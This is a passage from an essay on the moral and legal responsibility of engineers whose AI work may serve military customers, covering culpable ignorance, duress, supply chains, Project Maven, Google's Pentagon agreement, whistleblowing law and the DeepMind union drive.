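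Other philosophers disagree more completely with Rosen. George Sher gives the example of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses. She made no earlier bad choice and wished the dog no harm, but she still seems blameworthy because she could and should have remembered. Elizabeth Harman and others accept that ignorance of the facts can excuse someone but deny that moral ignorance can. In their view, an engineer who knows that her software will kill innocent people, and sees nothing wrong with that, is to blame because she cares too little about those people.

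Rosen is right that it would be unfair to blame people for failing to learn something they had no chance of learning. But his conclusion is hard to accept because it gives a better excuse to workers who care less about the people their work affects, since they are less likely to think they ought to check. FitzPatrick's account avoids this problem and still excuses employees whose companies withheld the information from them. It can also allow for degrees of blame. Goodrich defends the view that people whose ignorance is their own fault are to blame for what they then do, but not necessarily as much as if they had known. The negligent engineer would deserve some blame for the surveillance, but perhaps less than a colleague who knew about it.

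### How much a worker has to ask

Rosen's notes also help with how hard someone has to look. In his example, Ed strays onto private land while walking through the woods. Ed is to blame for trespassing if the owner had marked the boundary well and he carelessly missed the signs. He isn't to blame if he watched for signs and somehow missed them, even though he could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office beforehand. Rosen thinks morality requires ordinary prudence of Ed, not the maximal prudence of doing everything in his power to avoid harming others.

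What counts as ordinary prudence must depend on the stakes. If Ed were planning to blow up tree stumps rather than just walk, he would have to check the records. Similarly, an engineer who adjusts a model's safety filters for a military customer ought to find out much more than one who fixes a spelling checker. Warning signs, such as a news report or a colleague's resignation, give her more reason to ask. It would usually be enough to ask her manager who the customer is and what it wants, and to read press coverage of the contract; she doesn't have to break into confidential files.

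Liguori knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind, though a quick search would have told her about it. Google's promises about weapons and surveillance were still in force, which gave her some reason to think she didn't need to check. The same ignorance would be harder to excuse in someone who joins today.

An employee who asks may get no answer, as Liguori found when a senior manager wouldn't let her raise Nimbus at a team meeting. By asking, the employee has done what ordinary prudence requires. The refusal is also some evidence that the project is harmful, since managers have less reason to avoid discussing a harmless one, but companies keep many harmless contracts confidential too.

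### Secrecy inside the company

Sometimes a company keeps most of its staff from finding out what it is making. Pichai acknowledged that more than 100 people had at one point worked on Dragonfly, yet most of their colleagues heard of it only from the press. A Google engineer then wrote an internal memo with details of the project, and The Intercept reported that Google suppressed the memo. The prototype reportedly linked people's searches to their phone numbers.

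An engineer on the project later told The Intercept that Google had shut its privacy and security teams out of it. A Google director of security and privacy said she "saw no sidelining whatsoever", and the company called its privacy reviews non-negotiable. If the engineer was right, Google kept information from the employees whose job was to foresee this kind of harm.

Employees also had reason to doubt Pichai's assurance that Dragonfly wasn't close to launch. According to a transcript, Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, said at a July 2018 meeting that he wanted the app ready to launch in six to nine months, though he called the future unpredictable. In March 2019, three months after reports that Google had effectively shut Dragonfly down, employees said that about 100 people were still assigned to it.

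An executive who hides a project from the people contributing to it takes away their chance to refuse, so he should bear the blame for their part as well as his own. If someone improved Google's ordinary search engine in 2017 and colleagues secretly reused her code in Dragonfly, she was as innocent as the engineer who thought she was working for a museum. Once the press had described the project, she could no longer claim the same innocence for new work on that code.

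### Work in pieces

Employees can also lack knowledge when nobody is hiding anything. Programmers usually divide a large system into modules, which other people can use without knowing how they work inside. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) examines how this affects developers' views of responsibility, using interviews with 27 people on four continents who worked on AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. Participants often acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job.

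They gave different reasons depending on how close they were to the final product. One, whose work was far from any particular use, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and didn't see how he could prevent a buyer from using one to make gun barrels. Another assembled demonstrations of machine translation from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had built on, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client. A third led a technical team that made virtual reality software for defence companies. Programme managers dealt with the customers, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", and he wanted even less contact with customers.

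Widder and Nafus thought the man who made the translation demonstrations sincerely believed what he said. This makes it harder to accuse him of wilful ignorance, which involves avoiding knowledge on purpose. But if everyone in a chain of suppliers assumes that the next person will check, nobody may end up checking. A thoughtful engineer could notice that, so the man's sincerity may reduce his blame without removing it.

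Other participants wanted to know more. One couldn't say whether the US Army used his software, and wished someone would tell him where it went and for what purpose. Another looked through the training videos for a project her client described as "object tracking", and may have been the only one on her team who did. The videos showed garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning until nine at night, and she worried the software would record their breaks as idle time. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

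Widder and Nafus found some participants through their own contacts, and only one of the 27 was a woman. So the interviews show how some developers explain their responsibilities, but not how common each attitude is. A developer who believes something isn't his job may still have a duty to do it.

Better communication would solve only part of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that some risks appear only when technologies from different suppliers interact, so each supplier might check its own part carefully and find nothing wrong. An engineer will also struggle to trace where her work goes. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, found about 9,700 organisations in public documents about the industry, but warn that such documents leave out private deals.

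### Models without a fixed purpose

Participants in the interview study thought that the range of possible uses narrows as software gets closer to a particular customer. By that reasoning, a general model such as Gemini has a very wide range of uses, because the people who train it work far from any particular customer. They can't know everything customers will do with it, since many customers haven't decided yet.

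But workers can know the range of likely uses. A researcher who makes Gemini better at planning can be confident that companies will use it to schedule deliveries and, since April 2026, that the Pentagon may use it to plan missions. Skerker would say that she isn't responsible for an air strike she couldn't have identified. Philosophers who think responsibility requires only foreseeing harm of a general kind would be more likely to hold her responsible.

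Her responsibility also depends on when she did the work. Google's later decisions can't make her guilty for improvements she made in 2024. But if she read the terms of the Pentagon agreement and kept improving the model, she made a new decision with more information.

### Uses that the supplier can't see

Even a supplier that tries to find out how the military uses its model may fail. In early January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later asked Palantir whether the forces had used Anthropic's AI in the operation. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access to the software. Pentagon official Emil Michael recalled worrying that a guardrail might stop the model working during the next operation and endanger American lives.

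Anthropic's contract restricted how the military could use its models, but the company still had to ask someone else how they had been used. In July, Turner wrote that Anthropic's chief executive still didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A Google engineer has even less chance of finding out. If Turner is right that the military will run Gemini on computers with no connection to Google, there may be nobody at the company she can ask. In that case, she isn't to blame for not knowing whether Gemini played a part in a particular strike, because no reasonable inquiry would have told her.

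### Agreeing not to know

Somebody at Google agreed to this arrangement, though. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act or omission a "benighting act" if it leaves a person unaware that her later conduct is wrong. Failing to read a safety manual is one example, and signing a contract that hides a customer's activities looks like another. Turner also points out that Google can't weigh benefits against harms, as Hassabis says it does, if it doesn't know what the military does with Gemini.

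Armies can have good reason for secrecy. If one told its suppliers about a planned raid, the information could leak and get soldiers killed. A company that insisted on knowing every use could hardly supply an army, so accepting some ignorance can't be wrong in itself. It matters more whether the company could have reduced the risk of misuse in another way. It might insist on binding limits, or on an auditor with a security clearance who can check uses the company isn't allowed to see. Turner's proposal included both. He accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but Google could then have walked away.

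Rosen would say that the executives are to blame only if they knew that they ought not to sign. If they sincerely believed Google's public claim that the agreement was a responsible way to support national security, he would excuse them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Guerrero thinks that someone who realises that an act may well be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if her uncertainty isn't her fault, because we should hold back when we might do serious harm. Hundreds of employees had written to Google's leaders about the dangers, so the executives can't easily claim that the possibility of harm never occurred to them.

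Guerrero's standard seems better for people who sign contracts, since weighing risks is a large part of their job. An executive who signs away both the right to control how a product is used and the right to know should be held responsible for exposing other people to the risk. If the military then uses Gemini to bomb a school, he can't excuse himself by saying nobody told him, although we might still blame him less than someone who knew about the plan.

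This is harder to extend to engineers, who didn't negotiate the agreement. But an engineer who reads its terms and keeps improving Gemini has accepted a smaller version of the same bargain. She can't put off her decision until she hears of a harmful use, because she may never hear of one.

### Deciding without knowing

One way to decide is to weigh each possible outcome by how likely it is. Suppose an engineer is considering an improvement that only she could make. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the military will use it to plan rescues and save two lives, and a 10 per cent chance that it will use it to choose targets, wrongly killing 30 civilians. If she does the work, she can expect to save 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 lives and cause 0.1 × 30 = 3 deaths, a net loss of 1.2 lives. So she should decline, even though the military will probably use her work for rescues.

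If she could find out the purpose first, she would do the work only if it was for rescues, and would save 1.8 lives on average. This gives her a strong reason to ask, even when she expects a reassuring answer.

If the purpose is secret, whether she should do the work depends on her estimate. The expected gains and losses are equal at 6.25 per cent, so she should do the work at 5 per cent but not at 10 per cent. Hardly anyone outside the military could tell which of those two figures is more accurate. She can look at whether the customer has accepted binding limits before, how it has treated civilians and whether it investigates its mistakes. Refusing limits is some evidence that the customer wants to do what they would forbid, but it might just dislike giving suppliers a veto.

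Guerrero's principle of restraint would simplify the decision, but applying it to every conceivable misuse would rule out work on almost any general-purpose software. It is more reasonable when the possible harm is grave and there are specific reasons to expect it, such as a contract that allows the customer to use the model to choose targets.

She may also be able to make a harmful use less likely without knowing who would attempt it. Widder and Nafus recommend that developers ask what their software makes easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. One participant's team removed parts of its toolkit that would have made it easy to turn software that finds faces into software that identifies people. A determined user could still have trained a system to identify people, but with more work. Google's engineers can build similar obstacles into Gemini, although the 2026 agreement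 requires the company to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

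## Money, careers and legal risk

An engineer who has learned enough to think she ought to refuse may still be afraid to. She could lose her salary, her shares or her right to live in the country, and the company might sue her if she criticises it in public. If she stays, her fear may excuse her for doing something wrong. Or the sacrifice may be so large that morality doesn't require it, in which case staying isn't wrong.

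### Duress and Aristotle's "mixed" actions

Duress is pressure from a threat, as when gangsters threatened to beat Dudley the grocer. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses it alongside the case of a sea captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. He calls such actions "mixed", because nobody would choose them for their own sake but any sensible person would choose them in those circumstances. He thinks they are closer to voluntary than to involuntary, since the captain decides what to do and does it himself.

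In Aristotle's other example, a tyrant holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless he does something shameful. Aristotle says we pardon people who give in to pressure no one could withstand. But he adds that there are some things a person should die rather than do, and he ridicules the reasons that supposedly compelled Euripides' Alcmaeon to kill his mother. So whether a threat excuses an act depends on how serious the threat is compared with the wrong.

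Aristotle also rejects the excuse that pleasant things compel us. If they did, he argues, everything we do would be compulsory, because we do everything for the sake of something pleasant or admirable. The same argument applies to an engineer who stays in a job she thinks is wrong because she wants a bigger house. Money is harder to classify than pleasure, though, because it also pays for rent and medicine.

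The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers. Roughly, someone who turns down an offer is no worse off than she would normally have been, while someone who defies a threat is worse off. A company that advertises a well-paid job on a targeting system is making an offer. If it tells an engineer who has worked on search for six years to join the targeting team or leave, that is much more like a threat, because she could normally have expected to keep her job.

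Criminal courts would not treat either case as duress. They usually require a threat of death or serious injury, and English law doesn't accept even that as a defence to murder. Moral excuses come in degrees, so lesser pressure can still reduce a person's blame.

### How much morality can demand

In 1972, Peter Singer argued that if we ought to ruin our clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, we also ought to give up luxuries to save people from famine abroad. His argument seems to require us to keep giving until it would hurt us as much as it helped others, and many philosophers think morality can't demand that much. Samuel Scheffler proposed a limit in 1982. He thought people may give their own interests extra weight, so that nobody has to bring about the best outcome if:

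`H ≤ M × C`

Here H is how much worse the outcome will be if she doesn't, C is what she would have to sacrifice, and M is a number greater than one. Suppose an engineer makes the world 50 units worse by staying, and M is 5. She may stay if she would have to sacrifice at least 10 units by leaving. An engineer whose family would have to leave the country might lose 20, and one who would only have to spend a few weeks interviewing might lose 1. Nobody can really measure harm like this, but the formula shows why staying in the same job could be permissible for one person and wrong for another.

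Shelly Kagan objected that Scheffler's rule would also let people harm others for their own benefit, so a man could poison a business rival if he stood to gain enough. Most of us think morality can require someone to sacrifice far more to avoid killing a stranger than to rescue one. An engineer who adapts a targeting model is somewhere in between, because she helps other people kill. It seems reasonable to make M smaller the closer a person's work is to the killing, which leaves the technician on the general cloud servers freer to consider his own interests.

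### A visa, unvested shares and an equal job

Imagine three engineers who adapt Gemini for choosing targets. All of them have read the contract and think the work is wrong.

The first would lose her visa. A foreign professional on an American H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Her husband's right to stay may depend on hers, and her children may have to change schools. If she would also be in danger in her home country, her situation begins to resemble that of the man whose family the tyrant is holding. But she can ask for a transfer or look for another sponsor while she still has a job, and her excuse lasts only as long as she has no safer way out. It also depends on what she is helping with. Having to move to a safe country might excuse her for continuing with work that could be misused, but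 not for helping with a strike she knew would hit a hospital.

The second would lose unvested shares, which an employer promises to hand over later if the employee is still there. Suppose he receives $200,000 of shares every January, and each grant vests in equal parts over four years. Just after his fourth grant, he has 200,000 + 150,000 + 100,000 + 50,000 = $500,000 to lose. Just before his fifth, he has $300,000 to lose. The amount keeps moving between these two figures for as long as the yearly grants continue, so if he waits until all his shares have vested, he will not leave while he is still receiving them.

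He would also lose less than $500,000. Most of it is pay for work he hasn't done yet, and another employer would probably give him shares of its own. He may have taken on a mortgage because he expected the money, and we might forgive him for waiting three weeks until the next shares vest, but it would be much harder to forgive him for waiting three years.

The third could find equal work within weeks, so she has almost no excuse. But her new employer may have an equally objectionable contract. Fortune reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar Pentagon terms, and that Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to have refused. To avoid such contracts, she may have to join a smaller company or a university and earn less, though she would probably still lose much less than the engineer with the visa.

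### What computer science students say

Many people first face this decision when they are looking for a job. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, recruited through university departments, professors and Reddit forums. Respondents named the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job. They then said how concerned they would be about their work being used for military purposes, or about helping a company that exploited workers, damaged the environment, invaded people's privacy or harmed their mental health.

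The last part of the survey depended on these answers. For example, if someone objected to military work but had applied to Alphabet or Amazon, they were told of the conflict and asked about it.

The main results cover the 90 respondents who were in their final year or had recently graduated. They ranked the six listed considerations as follows, with 1 as the most important.

| Consideration | Average rank |
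|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethics came last, but a ranking doesn't show what people would refuse to do. Someone who would never build a weapon but objects to no other work might sensibly rank ethics below location, because ethics rules out few jobs for them.

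Forty-eight per cent of respondents had no concern about military use of their labour. Thirty per cent were concerned or strongly concerned, but respondents estimated that only 17 per cent of the field felt that way. The gap was wider for privacy, where 22 per cent were strongly concerned but respondents put the figure for the field at 1 per cent. Abdalla and colleagues infer that respondents think the field cares less than it does. That would fit the experiments in which traders became too pessimistic about one another's morals, and it would make objecting seem lonelier and riskier than it is. But people who answer surveys without payment tend to be more socially engaged, as the researchers acknowledge, so the respondents may have been right about the rest of the field.

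Of the respondents who had applied to a company involved in something that concerned them, 55 per cent said the information made them less likely to apply for jobs there. Respondents gave very different reasons for their views and applications. One wrote of taking an internship from Satan to avoid becoming homeless, which would be a strong excuse if the danger was real. Another said an application depended on how much the company would pay to "buy my morals from me". Canadians were more likely to say they were desperate for any job, and Americans to mention pay and career progress. Some respondents said that someone else would do the work anyway. Others would accept a job at a company that sold cloud services to the military, but not at one that developed arms.

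Some respondents thought they had nothing to excuse, including one who thought it would be "an honor" to serve the country this way. The researchers classified the most common explanations, from 18 per cent of respondents, as "moral disengagement", which includes passing responsibility to others and playing down the harm. That label implies that these respondents were making excuses, but if Skerker is right about roles, someone who says that managers or legislators are responsible may sometimes be correct.

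The survey can't show what most graduates think. The sample was only 90 people, 61 of them in Canada, and the comparisons between smaller groups are only exploratory. Applying for a job is also a much smaller commitment than accepting one. Still, nearly all the respondents attended universities that taught some computing ethics, so they probably had some practice thinking about these questions.

### Extra pay for immoral work

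In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), the economists Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber used surveys, labour-market records and a laboratory experiment, and found that jobs people consider immoral tend to pay more. The records alone can't establish that immorality is the reason, because those jobs might also be stressful or insecure. But immoral work also paid more in the laboratory, where the researchers could control what the work involved. The people who least minded acting immorally were the most likely to end up doing immoral work.

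Economists call extra pay for work that many people would rather not do a "compensating differential". Employers often have to pay more for night shifts, and they may have to pay more for immoral work for the same reason. Suppose an engineer earns $230,000 on a targeting system and could earn $200,000 on similar civilian work, and the difference exists only because other engineers have moral objections. She can hardly use the loss of the extra $30,000 as an excuse for staying, because she gets that money for doing the work they object to.

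This argument doesn't apply to everyone who sells to the military. A researcher who improves Gemini for all its customers probably gets no extra pay for the Pentagon's use of it. And if scrupulous people keep turning such work down, less scrupulous people will do more of it, which was the worry about George the chemist's rival.

### The dismissals after the Nimbus sit-ins

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Some occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and streamed the protest online. Nine faced trespassing charges. Google first dismissed 28 people, and within days the total passed 50. It said all of them had been directly involved, but the campaign No Tech for Apartheid accused it of also dismissing people who hadn't taken part. A month earlier, Google had dismissed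 an engineer who interrupted a company event by shouting that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide".

The dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law in most private companies. The Board does not seem to have ruled on the complaint.

American law gives employees some protection when they protest together, even if they have no union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by dismissing seven machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

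The Nimbus protesters have a harder case to make than the machinists because they were objecting mainly to what a customer might do to people in Gaza, not to their own working conditions. They could reply that what an employer makes you work on is one of your working conditions, but that argument is easier to make for engineers on Nimbus than for colleagues who didn't work on it. Their method may also count against them. In 1939, the Supreme Court allowed a company to dismiss workers who had occupied its factory, even though the company had broken labour law. Occupying an office for a day is much less drastic, but the law protects it less securely than a letter or a walkout.

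The dismissals made the risk of protesting more believable to everyone who stayed, but the risk depends on the kind of protest. Turner and Kirsch publicly attacked the Pentagon agreement in April 2026 and were still at DeepMind months later. The dismissal of workers who occupied an executive's office is a weak excuse for refusing to sign a letter.

### Refusing and disclosing

Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that closed his department and moved him to one making turrets for tanks. He looked for a transfer, but all the company's remaining departments made weapons, so he quit. Indiana refused him unemployment benefits. In 1981, the Supreme Court ruled that this violated his freedom of religion. Thomas had said he was willing to make steel that might end up in a tank. The judges thought he was entitled to draw a line between steel and turrets, and that it wasn't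 their business to decide whether it was reasonable.

The ruling gave Thomas benefits but not his job back, and it depended on his religion. American employers must also try to accommodate religious objections to particular tasks, unless doing so would be a substantial burden. Regulators extend that duty to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. So a committed pacifist might have a legal right to ask for other work, but an engineer who objects only to a single contract would probably find it harder to claim that right.

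Workers who disclose wrongdoing have different protections. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The wrongdoing can be in any country. She qualifies most easily by telling her employer. To be protected if she goes to a newspaper, she must normally have raised the matter already, or reasonably fear that her employer would punish her or hide the evidence. She must also reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. These rules are fairly close to De George's conditions for whistleblowing. The Act gives no protection if the disclosure is itself a crime, as it may be when the information is an official secret.

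An engineer at DeepMind who learned that Gemini kept selecting hospitals as targets might therefore be protected if she told her managers. She probably wouldn't be protected if she only called a lawful contract immoral, because that would be an opinion about facts everyone already knew. Most of the recent critics at DeepMind were making this second kind of complaint.

The United States has no general whistleblowing law for private employees. A federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking connected with a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It covers reports to certain people, such as a member of Congress or an inspector general, but not to the press. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government.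 That exception covers much of what the protesters feared from contracts that allow "any lawful use".

### The lifetime ban on criticism

After the resignations of October 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain checked their contracts for the lifetime non-disparagement clause that Liguori had signed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some began petitioning managers to remove it. They were concerned that the clause could deter them from warning the public about dangerous AI, as well as from speaking out about military contracts.

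Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". The distinction is reasonable, because she could look for another job, while the legal costs alone of a dispute with one of the world's richest companies could ruin her.

Google might not have been able to enforce the clause. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so the clause could lawfully restrict only other kinds of criticism, and a court might have refused to enforce a lifelong ban even on those. One employee quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* said that if the company can't enforce the clause, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". A clause can intimidate employees without being tested in court, because few will risk a lawsuit to find out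 whether they would win.

In November, Google promised its UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees. This removed much of the risk for people who had left, though a statement to staff is easier to withdraw than a signed amendment. The promise didn't help people who wanted to criticise Google while still working there. Google also began leaving the clause out of new contracts but did not change the old ones. By 1 December, it was considering changing those retroactively, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026).

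Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI laboratory with such a restrictive clause. OpenAI once had similar terms. In its exit documents, it threatened to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they agreed never to criticise the company. In May 2024, it apologised for the documents and released most former employees from the promise. The threat was more serious than the loss of unvested shares, because the employees had already done the work.

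### The union at DeepMind

A worker who refuses alone bears all the risk, while a union can spread it among its members and negotiate terms that make refusing safer. In May 2026, after nearly all the voting members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, that union and Unite asked Google to recognise them. According to Morning Star's *Google DeepMind workers launch union recognition bid*, they wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse to work on particular projects.

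Reuters (2026) reported on 20 May that Google had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but had agreed to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called the talks a "historic first" and did not mention Google's refusal in its opening.

The talks went badly. John Chadfield, the union's national officer for technology, complained that management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November, the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would be binding on Google. About 1,000 staff were eligible, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in Wired. DeepMind said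 it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith throughout.

By 1 December, organisers expected a vote soon. They told Steinhorn that it would cover 1,200 people in London and that they hoped more than half would take part. These figures come from union supporters, so they may be optimistic. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces.

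Winning the ballot might not get the staff what they most want, a say over the contracts and technologies they work on. DeepMind argues that they may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The company has a point. When the Committee imposes recognition in Britain, the employer is required to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more, so Google wouldn't have to discuss ethics.

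Workers may find it easier to pursue an individual right to refuse than an end to the contracts. In 1977, a union threatened to stop the BBC broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, so the union had no legal protection. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it might have been one if the union had asked for a term in its members' employment contracts letting them refuse to work on such broadcasts. Parliament has since tightened the definition of a trade dispute. Even so, DeepMind's staff have a stronger legal position when they seek limits on what Google can require of them than when they ask it to change its customers.

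### Whether employers share the blame

If pressure excuses a worker, someone else may still be to blame for what she does. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam was more to blame than Jim because he forced Jim to shoot. An executive who told the engineer on a visa to adapt the targeting model or lose her job would bear much of the blame for her work. But his guilt doesn't automatically reduce hers, since two people who rob a bank together can both be fully guilty. She has an excuse only because of what she stood to lose.

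Employers don't create all the pressure on workers, since governments write the visa rules and landlords set the rents. A company doesn't threaten anyone just by paying well and employing foreigners. But suppose several engineers turn down the targeting work, and their manager gives it to the one on a visa because he knows she can't risk saying no. He deserves blame for using her vulnerability to get work done that freer people refused, even though he didn't make her vulnerable and may never mention her visa.

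Some kinds of pressure also have innocent purposes. Companies delay handing over shares mainly to keep employees, and the delay affects many people besides engineers with troubled consciences. It is harder to find an innocent purpose for a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism of the company. A confidentiality agreement can protect the company's secrets, so the clause mainly discourages former employees from sharing opinions and facts that aren't secret. If a former employee stayed silent about a serious danger for fear of the clause, the executives who kept it in her contract would share the blame for her silence.

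An employer can reduce the pressure by letting people refuse particular projects without a penalty, as the DeepMind organisers want. If Google gave its engineers a right to refuse military work and honoured it, an engineer who joined a targeting project she disapproved of could no longer excuse herself by saying she had to. The engineer on a visa might still worry that her manager would hold a refusal against her in the next round of layoffs.

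## Whether refusals and resignations change anything

An engineer who gives up her salary or her visa to avoid a project may lead her employer to drop the contract. Even then, the people the customer is bombing may be no better off, because the customer may buy similar software elsewhere. The protests may deter other companies from taking the work, or may simply leave them more business.

### Why Google gave up Maven

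Employee protest almost certainly led Google to give up Maven. According to Gizmodo, Diane Greene told staff on 1 June 2018 that the company would not renew the contract and that the backlash had been terrible for Google. Gizmodo's sources were unnamed, but executives seldom explain a decision so frankly. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) also attributes the decision to the protest. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*, one protester wrote in a celebratory email that Greene had also ruled out "similar" Pentagon contracts.

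The separate effect of the resignations is much harder to judge because, in the same few months, about 4,000 employees signed the letter, more than 1,000 academics signed another, and the press covered the dispute closely. A company of 85,000 can easily do without a dozen people. Their leaving may have convinced executives that others would follow, but nobody has published evidence of that.

Giving up the contract also cost Google fairly little. Greene had told staff it was worth only $9 million, although internal emails obtained by The Intercept included a forecast that the work could grow to $250 million a year. Google also faced a backlash in Washington, which Pichai tried to calm by meeting senior defence officials, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*. Bob Work, who had approved Maven as deputy secretary of defense, called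 the relationship "quite fraught" in *Google announces withdrawal from DoD's JEDI cloud contract* (Wagner, 2018).

Google's decision to pass up a $10 billion cloud contract that October is weaker evidence of the protesters' influence, because the company cited its missing certifications as well as its AI Principles. Jack Poulson, who had resigned over Dragonfly, later studied federal procurement records. In *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), he argues that Amazon or Microsoft was almost certain to win, and that Google was therefore mostly sparing itself an embarrassing defeat.

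A quieter refusal may have mattered here. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's computers from everyone else's. Agencies with sensitive data often require one. Google postponed the feature, so for a time it lacked something it needed to compete for military work. The nine engineers kept their jobs. If the delay contributed to the missing certifications, their refusal helped keep Google out of a contract a thousand times the size of Maven, but nobody has established that it did.

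### Who did the work instead

The Pentagon lost much less than the protesters had hoped. Google kept working on Maven until its contract ended in 2019, and the military went on using Google's algorithms after that. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, explains that another company maintained the algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. The takeover interrupted the military's use of the algorithms more than a year and a half after the protesters had won.

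Google was never Project Maven's main contractor. It worked through ECS Federal, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* identifies as Maven's primary support contractor. Tech Inquiry's *DNL DataFusion* cites a count by the Pentagon's inspector general showing that Maven issued four contracts between September 2018 and February 2020, three of them to ECS.

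Poulson also found that Microsoft and Amazon had won subcontracts worth $30 million and $20 million under ECS's deals, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. These subcontracts don't mention Maven, but others under the same deals do, so the two companies probably worked on it.

Many accounts, including *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS, say that Palantir took over from Google. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson calls that description questionable because public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft went on to do. Google and Palantir also did different work. Google's algorithms found objects in drone footage, while Palantir built the platform that displays such detections alongside other intelligence.

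Maven grew enormously, regardless of who took over the work. More than 100,000 military personnel were using Palantir's platform by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible without it.

Maven might have grown even faster if Google had stayed. Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback, and one member of the Maven team blamed the company's resistance for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. The military had not used Maven in that strike, and the team member argued that the software would have shown the operators who they were about to hit if the protests had not delayed it.

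He can't know that. Early in the project, Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time, and the Pentagon kept Google's algorithms for months after Google left, so the protest can explain only part of any delay. But if a refusal does slow a customer down, it delays uses that would have spared people as well as uses that kill them. An engineer who refuses because of the consequences has to consider both kinds of use.

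### How Google went back to the Pentagon

Google never promised to avoid the armed forces altogether, and it was soon selling to them again.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Google wins a secure cloud contract from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit |
| December 2022 | The Pentagon names Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion |
| February 2025 | Google drops its list of excluded applications |
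| December 2025 | The Pentagon chooses Gemini for a platform open to about three million staff |
| March 2026 | Google begins supplying the Pentagon with AI agents for unclassified work |
| April 2026 | Google signs the classified agreement |

The 2020 contract was consistent with the AI Principles. By Poulson's account, Google had decided to support the Pentagon's cloud computing and cybersecurity but avoid direct work on weapons. So the 2018 protesters won a limit on weapons work that made a real change in what Google would build. But executives had the power to delete that limit, and did so after just under seven years.

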